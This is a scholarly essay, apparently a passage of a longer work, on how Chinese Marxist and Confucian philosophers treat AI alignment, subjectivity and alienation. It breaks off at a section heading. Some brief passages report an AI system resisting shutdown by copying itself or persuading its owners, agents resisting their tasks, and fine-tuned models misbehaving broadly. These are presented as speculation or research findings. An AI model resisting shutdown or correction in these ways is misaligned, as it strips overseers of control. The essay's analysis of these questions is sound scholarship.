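# Marxist and Confucian ideas of the human subject in Chinese thinking on AI alignment

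## Who the Chinese philosophers of AI are and what they mean by alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. The idea took shape among scientists and philosophers writing in English. A number of Chinese academic philosophers have since taken it up. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang 2026) cites five Chinese papers on value alignment from 2024 alone. Many of these philosophers raise questions that English-language writers seldom treat as part of alignment. They ask whether people who live with AI remain subjects, meaning beings who act on the world and set their own ends. Some suspect a new case of alienation, the condition in which people's own products come to dominate them. Others worry about how machine companions affect the family ties that Confucians consider the basis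 of morality.

Marxism and Confucianism supply much of this vocabulary, but far from all of it. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) found 151 articles on AI ethics in China's main academic database for the first half of 2025, and noted that Chinese authors on the subject often draw on Western philosophy. Xia's (2025) *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an influential proposal for replacing alignment, cites 27 works, of which only two are by Chinese philosophers and none is by Marx or Confucius.

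### Where the philosophers work

Chinese universities divide philosophy into eight branches: Marxist philosophy, Chinese philosophy, foreign philosophy, logic, ethics, aesthetics, religious studies, and the philosophy of science and technology. Zhang and Han (2024), in *Western Philosophy in Contemporary China*, count 143 universities with philosophy programmes, 48 of which can award doctorates. China produced 24 doctorates in philosophy in 1990 and 711 in 2022.

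Marxism is also studied outside philosophy. According to the Marxism Research Network, a website for Marxist scholarship, Marxist Theory is its own "first-level discipline", with the same rank as philosophy in the official catalogue. Separate schools of Marxism teach it, along with the political courses that all students must take. Their staff also write about technology. Liu Baojie, who has written a history of the Chinese philosophy of technology, is a professor in the school of Marxism at Qufu Normal University.

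The branch closest to AI grew out of "dialectics of nature" (*ziran bianzhengfa*), a field named after the unfinished book in which Friedrich Engels looked for dialectical laws in the natural world. In *试论“自然辩证法”课程的转型与建设*, an essay on reforming the university course of that name, Zhu and Fu (2014) recall that the drafters of China's 1956 science plan adopted the label provisionally for a field between philosophy and the natural sciences. Zhu and Fu complain that the field has been treated as both an academic discipline and political theory ever since.

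Engineers have taken part in Chinese philosophy of technology from the start. *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* (Liu Baojie, 2026) traces the field to two short papers of 1957, one of them by Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics. In 1960 a group in Harbin published an analysis of the contradictions within a machine tool, and Mao Zedong liked it enough to ask for a sequel. The philosophers of technology held their first national conference in 1985. Liu now sees two main lines of work: one on the problems of intelligent machines, including value alignment, and one that goes back to Marx's own writings on machinery. He urges his colleagues to go further with both the ethics of new technologies and the Marxist tradition, so his report of a "return" to Marx is partly a recommendation.

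Two journals still use the old name. The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (*Ziran bianzhengfa tongxun*), which published the papers by Xia, by Sun and Wang and by Liu, has appeared since 1979 under the supervision of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to its *About the Journal*. A sister journal, *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, dates from 1985. Ethicists have *Studies in Ethics*. The most general outlets are *Philosophical Research* and *Social Sciences in China*. *National Humanities and Social Sciences Organizations and Institutions* (Yang, 2024) lists both among the 82 journals of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the leading state research institution for the humanities and social sciences.

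Scholars of Confucianism work mostly in the branch called Chinese philosophy, and foreign readers are most likely to encounter their work. Boer (2025), in *Marxist Philosophy in China*, warns that English translations favour traditional thought so heavily that a foreign student may mistake it for the whole of philosophy in China. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not set human beings above everything else. The philosophers Song has in mind were mostly trained in those three traditions, so Boer's caution applies here too. Song reports that the Confucians among them are the most worried, because care robots affect the family norms on which Confucian ethics rests.

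### Money and official language

The most prestigious grants come from the National Social Science Fund, which the Communist Party's Central Committee established in 1986. Holbig (2014) showed in *Shifting Ideologics of Research Funding* that the office in charge of the fund sat inside the Party's propaganda department, now called the "Publicity Department" in English. The Party reorganised the office in 2018, but according to Yang, its duties still include tasks assigned by that department.

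In its 2026 call, the National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences (全国哲学社会科学工作办公室, 2026) offers 200,000 yuan for an ordinary project and 350,000 for a key one. It names Xi Jinping Thought as the guide for the call and asks for a "correct political direction". Project leaders must check everything they publish under the grant for political orientation as well as quality. But the office says it issues no list of topics for each discipline. Applicants write their own titles, and specialists judge the proposals anonymously in the first round.

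The office does issue a list of broad directions. The one for the National Social Science Fund (国家社会科学基金, 2026) begins with Xi Jinping Thought, Marxist theory, and the combination of Marxism with traditional Chinese culture, and places "AI development and governance" and "technology ethics" further down. Shenzhen's guide for city grants, *深圳市哲学社会科学规划2026年度课题指南* (2026), also starts with seven topics on the Party's theories and lists the ethics of human-machine relations fifteenth. A philosopher of AI therefore works on an approved subject and has good reason to present it in official language.

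It is harder to say how much the words constrain the thought. Holbig describes social scientists as tightrope acrobats who avoid sensitive terms in their titles and use foreign debates as stand-ins for domestic ones. Scholars have at times faced penalties. In 1987, during a campaign against "bourgeois liberalisation", the editors of the Journal of Dialectics of Nature published a self-criticism for having praised the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi, and declared that spreading Marxist philosophy ought to be their most basic task.

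The grants that today's authors declare are a poor guide to what they argue. Xia has money from the national fund for a study of embodied cognition, but uses no Marxist vocabulary. Liu has a grant from the same fund for the philosophy of value-sensitive design in AI, but calls for a return to Marx. Sun and Wang hold a Ministry of Education grant for a project on how online culture, seen through Xi Jinping Thought on Culture, might relieve students' "poverty of meaning". Sun also works in the student affairs department of a university Party committee. Yet the two attack anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand above all other beings, rather than defend the official principle that AI should be human-centred. They propose to think of humans and AI as two subjects side by side.

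Any political influence on these papers may show in what they omit. Xia warns that a single machine ethics could strengthen the power of whoever operates the machines, to the point of dystopia. The dominant values he mentions are those of white, middle-class Western men, and he does not mention a Chinese operator, whether company or state. Sun and Wang blame capital for rushing untested products to market and do not discuss government use of AI. But these omissions may have innocent causes, and two papers are a small sample.

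### "Alignment" in English and in Chinese

English-language writers use a few terms for the ideas these philosophers are responding to. *Value alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour and aims agree with human values or intentions. *Intent alignment* is narrower and means that the system is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system may still fail through incompetence, or carry out a bad wish very well. *Misalignment* means that a system's behaviour or aims depart from what people intend or value. Sun and Wang give the example of a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned seemingly well-aligned language models on a narrow coding task and found that the models began to misbehave on all kinds of tasks.

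*Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off without resisting or deceiving them. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. These terms describe the machine or people's control over it, not the state of the person using it.

Chinese authors usually tell the history of alignment through Western thinkers. Sun and Wang start with Isaac Asimov's 1942 laws of robotics, then turn to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. Sun and Wang credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Chinese translation in 2015, Russell's *Human Compatible*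 in 2020, and *The Alignment Problem*, by the American writer Brian Christian, in 2023.

Xia, like Sun and Wang, takes his definition of alignment from Christian, who asks how to ensure that models capture our norms and values, understand what we mean, and do what we want. Xia says that only the last of these is the goal and that the other two are means to it. His "value alignment" is therefore close to what English-language writers call intent alignment.

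It also shapes his diagnosis of what goes wrong in alignment failures. Xia retells the familiar stories of the sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop the brooms fetching water, King Midas, and Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. He argues that the wish in each story carried unstated intentions, such as not flooding the house. A person who missed such intentions would seem tactless rather than too clever, so he concludes that the fault is too little intelligence. This explanation fits the brooms better than the paperclips, because Bostrom's point was that a superintelligence might understand what people meant and have no reason to care. Xia recognises that danger but treats it as a separate problem, for which he proposes "value symbiosis" between humans and machines whose values differ.

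The translators' choice of words has had some effect. *Duiqi* is the ordinary verb for lining things up, such as text on a page. *Jiazhi duiqi*, "value alignment", specifies what has to line up. Christian's Chinese title, *Renji duiqi*, "human-machine alignment", identifies the two parties but leaves open which of them adjusts to the other. Sun and Wang make use of that openness. They hold that the notion of alignment already implies a balance, and ask what happens when people start adjusting their values to the machine's.

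In *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, Lin and Chang (2024) object that current methods rest on technocratic "cybernetics". The Chinese word for cybernetics, *kongzhilun*, literally means "theory of control", so a Chinese reader also hears the complaint that engineers want to control what they ought to understand. Sun and Wang go further and describe alignment as a kind of taming.

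### What "subjectivity" means here

The most important word in the Chinese debate is *zhuti*, "subject". Its first character means host or master, while its counterpart *keti*, "object", begins with the character for guest. A subject acts on the world and sets its own ends, and *zhutixing*, "subjectivity", is the standing and capacity of being a subject. English speakers tend to take "subjectivity" to mean private feeling or bias, as when a critic's judgement is called "merely subjective", but Chinese has a different word for that, *zhuguan*. Losing one's *zhutixing* therefore means being acted on by others, not becoming more objective.

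The term is used well beyond philosophy departments. The news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2026) reported that at an April 2026 forum on AI and the social sciences, an official of the national periodicals association urged editors to uphold the "subject position" of human beings, so that algorithms would not replace thought. A nation can also be a subject, and a survey of recent Marxist philosophy on the Marxism Research Network discusses building "cultural subjectivity".

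Subjectivity became a central theme around 1980, and the philosopher Li Zehou did more than anyone to make it one. Li's book on Kant, *Critique of the Critical Philosophy*, came out in 1979. Kant had argued that the mind itself supplies the forms, such as space, time and causality, in which we experience anything. Li explained the origin of these forms using Marx's idea of practice, the purposive material activity by which people change the world and themselves. He argued that ways of acting became ways of thinking over countless generations of making and using tools, so that each individual now finds ready in the mind the forms that the species had to develop.

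At a 1981 conference in Beijing marking the anniversaries of Kant's first *Critique* and Hegel's death, Li put forward the slogan "Yes to Kant, No to Hegel". According to Zhang and Han, Kant was then used to promote subjectivity and Enlightenment reason, with an emphasis on human rights and individual freedom. This was obviously politically pointed a few years after the Cultural Revolution. Philosophers had grown up with Soviet-style textbooks in which history followed objective laws and individuals mattered little.

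The word has kept both sides of this origin. One is humankind as the maker of tools; the other is the single person who thinks without a guardian. A Chinese author who writes that AI endangers subjectivity may mean either, and the difference matters, because a tool can enlarge the powers of the species while the person holding it learns to do less. (Many Marxist authors also use the term to deny that AI could ever be a subject itself.)

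### The obedient assistant

Suppose a schoolteacher has an AI assistant that does exactly what he wants. At first he asks it for lesson plans and polite replies to parents. Later he asks which pupil deserves the prize, what to say at the staff meeting, and whether his brother was right in last night's argument. The assistant picks up on his hints, doesn't lie to him, and stops when he tells it to. He is pleased with it. After two years he no longer forms a view before he asks. He has also learned to phrase his questions in the way the machine handles best, a habit that Sun and Wang think is common among AI users.

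It is hard to fault the assistant on the definitions above. It tries to do what the teacher wants and succeeds. It is corrigible, and he could switch it off tonight. A defender of value alignment in the broad sense might reply that the teacher surely values his own judgement, so a machine that let it weaken was never aligned with his values. But he never asked for help keeping it, and he would be annoyed by an assistant that held back answers for his own good. Has anything gone wrong, and if so, does the fault lie in the machine, in the teacher, or in the way of living and working that made the arrangement so convenient?

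## Subjectivity in Marxist philosophy and the case against AI as a subject

Many Marxist authors in China would say that the teacher's AI assistant cannot be at fault, because an AI system is not a subject and sets no ends of its own. They base this on Karl Marx's account of how human beings became subjects, which he sketched in the 1840s and returned to in *Capital*.

### How practice forms a subject

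In 1845 Marx wrote eleven short notes on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, *Theses On Feuerbach* (1924). He complained that earlier materialists had treated the world as something people look at. Idealists had noticed that the mind is active, but the only activity they knew was thinking. Marx started instead from "human sensuous activity, practice", meaning what people do to the world. In the third note, he responded to the materialist view that circumstances and upbringing make people what they are. He argued that people also change their circumstances, and change themselves as they do so.

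On this view, acting forms a subject's mind, rather than following from a mind that is already finished. He Lai and Xu Guozheng (2020), in *从“我思主体”到“类主体”*, present this as a break with Descartes, whose subject is an "I" certain of its own thinking. They call Marx's alternative the "species-subject" (*lei zhuti*).

Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* compares human work with that of animals. Bees, beavers and ants also build, but animals make only what they or their young immediately need, and they never reflect on what they are doing. People can think about their own activity and decide what to do. They also make things that nobody urgently needs, and they care whether the result is beautiful.

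The same manuscripts define objectification as human labour taking material form in an object. A carpenter's skill and idea of a table, for example, are embodied in the finished table. Chinese authors often say that people objectify their "essential powers" (*benzhi liliang*), such as knowledge, ability and ideals. Objectification is not harmful in itself, since through it a person "sees himself in a world that he has created". It becomes alienation when the product confronts its makers as a foreign power.

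In the best-known passage, from *Capital Volume One*, Marx says that a bee's cells put many an architect to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". Marx adds two points that matter for AI. The worker's purpose must govern his will throughout the job, which takes closer attention the duller the work is. The worker also changes his own nature as he changes the nature around him, because the work develops his dormant powers. A tool is something he puts between himself and his material to carry his activity to it, and it rusts or rots unless living labour uses it.

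Marx is less clear about whether a subject needs other people. The worker in that chapter could be working alone, yet the sixth of the notes on Feuerbach defines the human essence as "the ensemble of the social relations". Yang Xuegong (2014), in *广义历史唯物主义视野中人的本质问题及其哲学意义*, puts practice before social relations because the relations grow out of practice. He also distinguishes practice as the actual production of material goods in history from practice as free, conscious activity, which Marx regarded as the goal of history. Most paid work falls well short of the second sense, so an author who holds AI to that standard would also have to exclude many people as subjects.

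### The argument

Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, applies all this to machines. Yuan teaches in the school of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, and he was answering people who feared that AI might end human history, among them the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026) uses much the same reasoning about morality. Put together, the two papers argue as follows:

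1. Social practice makes subjects. By producing what they needed, people remade the world and themselves, and so became able to set purposes, choose between values and take responsibility.
2. An AI system is objectified human knowledge.
3. It has no needs and no purposes. It carries out instructions within limits that its algorithm and data fix.
4. It has no place in the relations of production, the relations of ownership and work in which people make their living. It therefore cannot have the moral feelings and responsibilities that grow up there.
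5. So it is not a subject.

Yuan says most about the third step, where he argues that AI lacks purpose, creativity and self-awareness. On purpose, he quotes Marx's passage on the architect and the bee. On creativity, he argues that people invented trains, electric light and computers, which nature would never have produced, whereas AI cannot invent anything. On self-awareness, he borrows a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a closed room, matching Chinese characters by a rule book so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, though he understood none of it. Yuan argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, likewise did not know that it was playing go.

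In Yuan's account, practice also runs in two directions. People put their powers into things, and as they work they take in the properties of things as knowledge. Yuan argues that AI does neither, because it has no needs or ideals to put into anything and its "learning" is not real learning. He calls it "Machine 2.0" and concludes that it can never surpass human beings in every respect or rule over them.

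The 2026 paper also argues that if people treated AI as a moral subject, they would hand over their moral judgement to it and lose sight of whoever holds power behind it. This may be a good reason not to call AI a moral subject, but it has no bearing on whether AI is one.

### Origins, products and relations

The first premise describes how humans became subjects. It does not show that this is the only way to become one, just as the evolution of birds does not show that only things with ancestors can fly. A Marxist can reply that being a subject is more like being a citizen than like flying, because it consists partly in having a history and relations with others.

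But newborn babies have produced nothing and do not yet take part in much. One answer, close to Li Zehou's, is that each child grows into forms of thought the species has already worked out. Language models, however, train on an enormous record of what earlier generations did and thought, so someone might say that they inherit the same forms. If there is a difference, it must be that the child acquires these forms by handling objects and living among people who, like the child, have wants and needs.

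Marxists in China disagree about how much the second premise proves. Wen Xu (2025), in *对象化数智劳动*, describes large AI models as the accumulated past labour of the people whose data went into them, and firmly denies that this is living labour. Xiao Feng (2024), in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究*, agrees that a model is a product and a tool, but points out that objectified labour used to be inert, whereas a model can learn and develop, so the boundary between objectified and living labour has become blurred and movable. Wu and Li (2025), in *From “Technological Empowerment” to “Human-Machine Integration”*, go further, starting from Marx's theory of the labouring subject and finding intentionality, autonomy and even a "capacity for valorization" in large models. This last claim is bold because orthodox Marxist economics holds that machines only pass on the value already in them and that only living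 labour adds new value.

Whichever of them is right, the fact that AI is a product matters less than it seems. Parents and teachers put years of work into a child, and the child does not become their instrument. The second premise is about where an AI system's abilities came from, not what the system now is.

The fourth premise is true as a description. Companies own AI systems and people use them, while the systems do not own anything, sell their labour or belong to a class. But slave-owning societies also regarded slaves as property and instruments, and slaves were still subjects. A Marxist would answer that slaves suffered and resisted, and that their owners had to use force because slaves had ends of their own. This is a good answer, but it appeals to needs and purposes rather than to the relations of production.

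A stress on relations can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Cheng Haidong teaches philosophy in the school of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang. In *The Moral Practice of Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2022), he and Chen Fan doubt that either a machine's inner mind or its outward behaviour can settle its moral role. They hold that AI agents gradually come to practise morality by interacting with people, social rules, technical standards and one another. If human beings are the sum of their social relations, it is not obvious why a machine with many such relations should have no moral standing.

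### Plans, proofs and needs

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and AI has changed a good deal since Yuan wrote in 2020. AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A typical agent drafts a plan, writes the code, runs tests and revises its work when a test fails. The passage about the architect, read literally, fits this process rather well, since a description of the result exists before the result and guides the work throughout.

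Yuan would answer that the agent merely follows instructions. But the worker in Marx's chapter also follows instructions. A capitalist has bought his labour, supervises him and owns what he makes, and Marx says that none of this alters the general character of the work. The worker can still make somebody else's end his own purpose.

A Marxist can better distinguish a worker from an AI agent by arguing that the worker took the job to earn a living. He would often rather be elsewhere, which is why dull work demands so much attention, and he may strike or quit. He takes on his employer's goal because he has goals of his own, whereas an agent, on this view, has only its task. Agents that abandon or resist their tasks may be counterexamples, so anyone who relies on this contrast would need to examine why they do it.

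Recent AI results have weakened the argument most on creativity. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and rewrite programs while an automatic test scores the results. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. By 2026 AI systems were also helping mathematicians prove new theorems.

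AlphaEvolve's algorithm is new, and nature would not have produced it unaided, so it meets the standard Yuan set with his examples of trains and electric lights. AI can also succeed in mathematics without trying variants until one scores well. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems by writing out full proofs. The systems had to find the arguments themselves, although the setters already knew the solutions.

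Yuan also argues that AI can never go beyond what its algorithm permits. This is true of every program in one sense, but it puts no useful limit on how original the output can be, since novelists can't go beyond what their brains permit either and still write original novels.

In *Providing Scientific Answers to the Fundamental Philosophical Questions Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers Marxists a safer position. He agrees that AI lacks a social character, a basis in practice, a history and the self-awareness of a subject. Yet he says that AI can "greatly surpass human thought" and will replace it in more and more activities. A March 2026 article on the Marxism Research Network similarly concedes that intelligent machines now reproduce imagination, ethical inclinations and "language games",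 which the Italian Marxist Paolo Virno had listed among the activities that show human subjectivity.

Someone who holds this view can accept that the matrix algorithm is original and still deny that AlphaEvolve is a subject, because mathematicians posed the question, kept working on it for more than fifty years, and were the ones who wanted the answer. This account of the history seems right. It shows that the discovery belongs to a human practice, but leaves open whether AlphaEvolve took part in that practice or served as its instrument.

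Yuan's remarks on learning are also out of date. He wrote that a neural network needs a new algorithm for each new kind of situation, but one language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. A better question is whether AI systems change themselves by acting, as Marx's worker does. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, but during reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a score and changes accordingly. This looks a little like developing one's powers through work, except that engineers choose what earns a high score.

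The remaining part of the third premise is that AI has no needs. Yuan observes that AI wants neither food and shelter nor beauty, and so ranks below animals in this respect. I think this is the strongest part of his case, though it fits poorly with Marx's claim that human beings truly produce only when they are free from physical need. Yuan could reply that only a creature with needs can be temporarily free of them. A robot that drives back to its charger has no stake in reaching it, and if the battery dies, its owner bears the loss.

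That is plausible for present machines. But Yuan claims that AI can never engage in practice. To support this, he would have to show that no artificial system could have anything to lose, and nothing in Marx's account of labour shows that.

Even if AI is not a subject, it does not follow that AI cannot rule people. Floods and epidemics harm people without being subjects, and Yuan allows that AI weapons under capitalism could threaten humanity with destruction. Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, makes the point from within Marxist studies. He writes that if an AI system comes to do far more than people can, continuing to argue about whether it is conscious or a subject is pointless, because what matters then is whether people have made a thing that escapes their control.

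### Tools, agents and quasi-subjects

Other Chinese philosophers deny that AI is still a tool. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University (2025) argues against the common view that narrow AI develops into general intelligence and then superintelligence through steady improvement of the same tool. Yang compares AI's actual development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it, and describes three ruptures. The technological rupture is the change from a tool to an agent. The philosophical rupture comes when machines are themselves knowers, with knowledge that does not depend on a human body. The ontological rupture affects human existence. Zhao Tingyang had used the term "upgrade of being" for what happens when a technology opens up a new way of life, but Yang thinks superintelligence would bring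 a "leap" too abrupt to be called an upgrade.

Yang Qingfeng argues that general intelligence would have a functional "quasi-subjectivity" (*ni zhutixing*), a compromise that does not require consciousness, while full subjectivity would come with superintelligence and the emergence of consciousness. The main evidence is RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot-control model that can follow commands absent from its robot training data and work out which object would do as a makeshift hammer. Yang Qingfeng thinks these abilities already amount to a degree of subjectivity and point towards machine consciousness.

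The hammer is an apt example, since Marx quotes Benjamin Franklin's definition of man as a tool-making animal. But Marx also says that some animals use and make tools in a rudimentary way. RT-2 shows that a robot can apply what it has learned to new objects, which is evidence against Yuan's view of learning but has very little bearing on consciousness.

A thought experiment about switching machines off shows the difference between a tool and an agent more clearly. A broken appliance doesn't resist being thrown away, but Yang Qingfeng suggests that a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or persuade its owners to keep it on. A defender of Yuan need not accept that such a machine would need to live. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system could resist shutdown just to complete its task. Even so, it would be odd to still call it a tool. Yang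 Qingfeng admits that the essay speculates about possible futures and does not try to prove that superintelligence is feasible.

Luo and Li (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also describe AI rising through three stages, from an instrument that carries its designers' moral choices, to a "collaborative subject", to a "quasi-subject". Their example of the last stage is the system that adjusts traffic lights in Hangzhou from live data and keeps revising its own methods. The example is strange because they reserve this stage for superintelligence, and a traffic controller does one narrow job. They grant that such cases are still far from true moral subjects.

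Luo and Li's theory doesn't really depend on the example. It comes from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that technologies mediate between people and the world. A chatbot makes some information more prominent and some less, and it encourages some actions and discourages others. Luo and Li say that AI matters to ethics because of this mediation, not because it resembles a human subject. A Marxist could agree with nearly all of this, since Marx had already written in his notes on Feuerbach that circumstances shape people, so the disagreement is mostly over the word "subject".

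The disagreement with Wei Yidong (2025) is more substantial. *人工智能发展如何抉择* places some AI in a "quasi-mind" state between having no mind and having one. "Quasi-subject" can thus mean either that a machine influences moral life as a participant would, or that it has something a little like a mind. Evidence of such influence is easy to find, but it does not support the claim that the machine has anything like a mind.

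### Practice and the Western criteria

English-language philosophers tend to distinguish moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. The word *zhuti* does not separate the two. Some Chinese ethicists also use the distinction. Yang Tongjin (2020), for example, traces how robot ethics has extended both categories to machines in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展*.

The least demanding criterion for agency is goal-directedness, which means pursuing an aim and adjusting behaviour when something gets in the way. Today's AI agents meet this criterion, but Kantians ask for more. *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, a University of Kansas report, describes Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu's argument that AI lacks practical judgement. A language model may still form the equivalent of maxims, the rules on which Kant thought people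 act, so it can imitate a moral agent without being one.

The usual criteria for being a moral patient are consciousness and interests. A being has interests if things can go well or badly for it, and many philosophers think this requires some capacity to feel. Chinese philosophers also argue in these terms. For example, Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, defend the possibility of conscious AI using functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

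Using practice as the test gives different results from all of these. A dog feels pain, pursues goals and has interests, so it is a moral patient on almost any Western account. But it does not practise in Marx's sense, because it does not remake its world according to a plan and change itself in the process. A conscious machine that only daydreamed would not practise either. So even if the Marxist argument succeeded, it would leave open whether people could wrong an AI system.

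The Western criteria also apply to an individual at a given time, whereas practice belongs to a species with a history. Examining a machine's code or behaviour at one time therefore could not show that it engages in practice. This makes the criterion hard to test, and sometimes makes it too easy to declare that a machine fails it.

The two sets of criteria overlap in places. Marx wrote of *conscious* life activity, and the needs that Yuan finds missing in AI are close to what English speakers call interests. A Marxist who argues from needs has to decide whether something can have needs without feeling, which is a question for the philosophy of mind. Not every author who works on Marxism argues from practice. In *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Li, Bai and Xiong (2025) of Fudan's Marxism institute appeal to personhood and human dignity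 to deny that AI is a subject.

The concept of practice is more useful for describing what can happen to people. The schoolteacher with the obedient assistant is as conscious as ever, and he still has goals and interests, which the assistant serves. But he now leaves the planning to the machine, the part of the work in which Marx's architect raises the building in imagination. If Marx is right that people develop their powers by using them, the teacher is losing some of his.

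## Alienation: when people's own products come to dominate them

Marxists use *alienation* (*yihua*) for the condition in which people's own products or activity confront and dominate them as a foreign power. The people affected must have made the thing or carry out the activity, be unable to direct it any longer, and have to adjust to it rather than it to them. An earthquake doesn't qualify because nobody made it, and a chair doesn't because it has no power over people. Alienation is worse than losing a skill, which can happen without anything gaining power over the person. The definition doesn't depend on feelings, so someone can be alienated and still be happy.

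### From the 1844 manuscripts to *Capital*

Marx worked out the idea in his manuscripts of 1844. He started from a claim he found in the economists of his day, that workers grow poorer the more wealth they produce, and derived four aspects of alienation from it:

1. Workers lose their product. It belongs to the employer, and since it adds to his capital, it also adds to his power to command them.
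2. Their activity is foreign to them too, because the product is only the result of the activity. They work in order to live, and stay away when nothing forces them to come.
3. They lose their "species-being", the human capacity for free and conscious activity. Work is where people could use that capacity, and it has become a mere means of staying alive.
4. They become strangers to other people. If the product and the work do not belong to the worker, Marx asked, to whom do they belong? Neither gods nor nature could own them, so it must be another human being.

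The fourth step is important for AI because a Marxist who finds that a machine dominates people must also ask who owns the machine.

Marx returned to the subject in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, with a theory of machinery. A craftsman guides a tool with his own skill, but in an automatic factory the skill is in the machines and the worker stands beside them. Wang Yaqi (2026) traces the argument in *Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era*. Individuals' knowledge accumulates into the "general intellect", Marx's term for the general knowledge of a society. Capital takes over science it did not create and builds it into machines. Each worker then encounters the knowledge of a whole society as an employer's property, and "dead labour", the past work stored in the machines, dominates living labour.

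Marx was also hopeful in the notebooks, where he thought that automation would reduce the work a society needs and could give everyone more free time. The general intellect arguably describes a language model better than a cotton mill, since the model is trained on much of what a society has written down.

In *Capital*, Marx added the idea of fetishism, which means treating the effects of social relations as natural powers of a thing. A coat's price looks like a property of the coat, like its weight, but it comes from the way people organise work and exchange. Unlike alienation, which concerns a product's effects on people, fetishism concerns how people misunderstand the product.

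Wen Xu regards large AI models as stored-up past labour and finds fetishism among their users. Because the finished answer shows no trace of the people whose work went into it, users take its usefulness for a property of the model itself. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑*, similarly criticises mistaking the social power in AI for a non-human one. Both have a point about who deserves the credit, and perhaps the money, but the abilities could still belong to the model now, even though they came from people's work.

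### Exploitation, dependence and dislike of machines

Chinese authors often discuss alienation and exploitation together, though the two are distinct. Xu Jingyi (2025), in *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究*, writes that AI has deepened the "super-exploitation" of gig workers by digital capital. For Marx, exploitation means that an employer keeps the value workers produce beyond what their wages cover. Doubling a courier's pay would reduce the exploitation but leave the courier just as much under the app's control. A landlord who takes half of a sharecropper's harvest but lets him farm as he likes exploits him without directing his work.

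Dependence also differs from alienation. Someone with poor eyesight depends on glasses but is not dominated by them. Cheng and Yu (2026), in *AI时代人机关系的演化和心智重塑*, start from the theory of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something people and their tools do together. They argue that AI can strengthen some mental functions and weaken others. Weakened functions are a loss, but they lead to alienation only if the person must then accept terms he cannot influence.

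People can worry about alienation without disliking technology. Marx wrote in *Capital* that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the capitalist use of machinery rather than the machinery itself. Xiao Feng's *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* compares today's worries about AI with the old fear of machines and looks for remedies in social institutions. Lan Yang's *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* judges technology by what it adds to production and by what it does for people's free and all-round development. Lan uses "technological alienation" for cases where a technology does very well by the first standard and badly by the second.

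### Digital labour and the machine system

Wen Xu's theory of digital labour explains how a product of many people could come to dominate them. People who use a model also supply it with training data, such as their questions and corrections. The model turns this material into text, code and video that a company can sell. The company claims the data as its own, which separates the people who produced it from their means of production, and then charges rent for access. Wen sees a contradiction in private monopolies owning large models that serve as public infrastructure.

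The theory treats every user as a worker, which stretches the meaning of the word. A tourist who asks a chatbot to recommend a restaurant does so by choice, and the company may not train on the conversation, so the tourist meets hardly any of the three conditions in the definition. The argument is stronger for people who wrote the training text before the model existed. A translator whose published work helped to train a model that now undercuts her fees meets all three conditions, since she helped to make the model, has no say in it, and has to lower her prices because of it.

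Wang Yaqi applies the theory of machinery more directly. She argues that workers would control machines if it were not for capital, which controls both and makes machines appear to control workers. She makes the same argument about AI under "digital capitalism", where the public produces data without noticing.

But she also thinks AI differs from the old machinery because it imitates the mind rather than the muscles, and that people now fear losing control of it more than losing their jobs. Her remedy is a "human-machine symbiont", with trust and even some shared feeling between the two. Recommending trust in AI is odd when she has just described it as a tool of capital, though she would presumably answer that she means AI under better institutions.

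Chen Zhong (2024), in *马克思的“机器体系”思想及其方法论意蕴*, is more hopeful about the machine system itself. Chen thinks people are increasingly becoming its conscious core, which is nearly the reverse of Marx's description of the worker as standing beside the production process.

### Selfish robots and machine-like people

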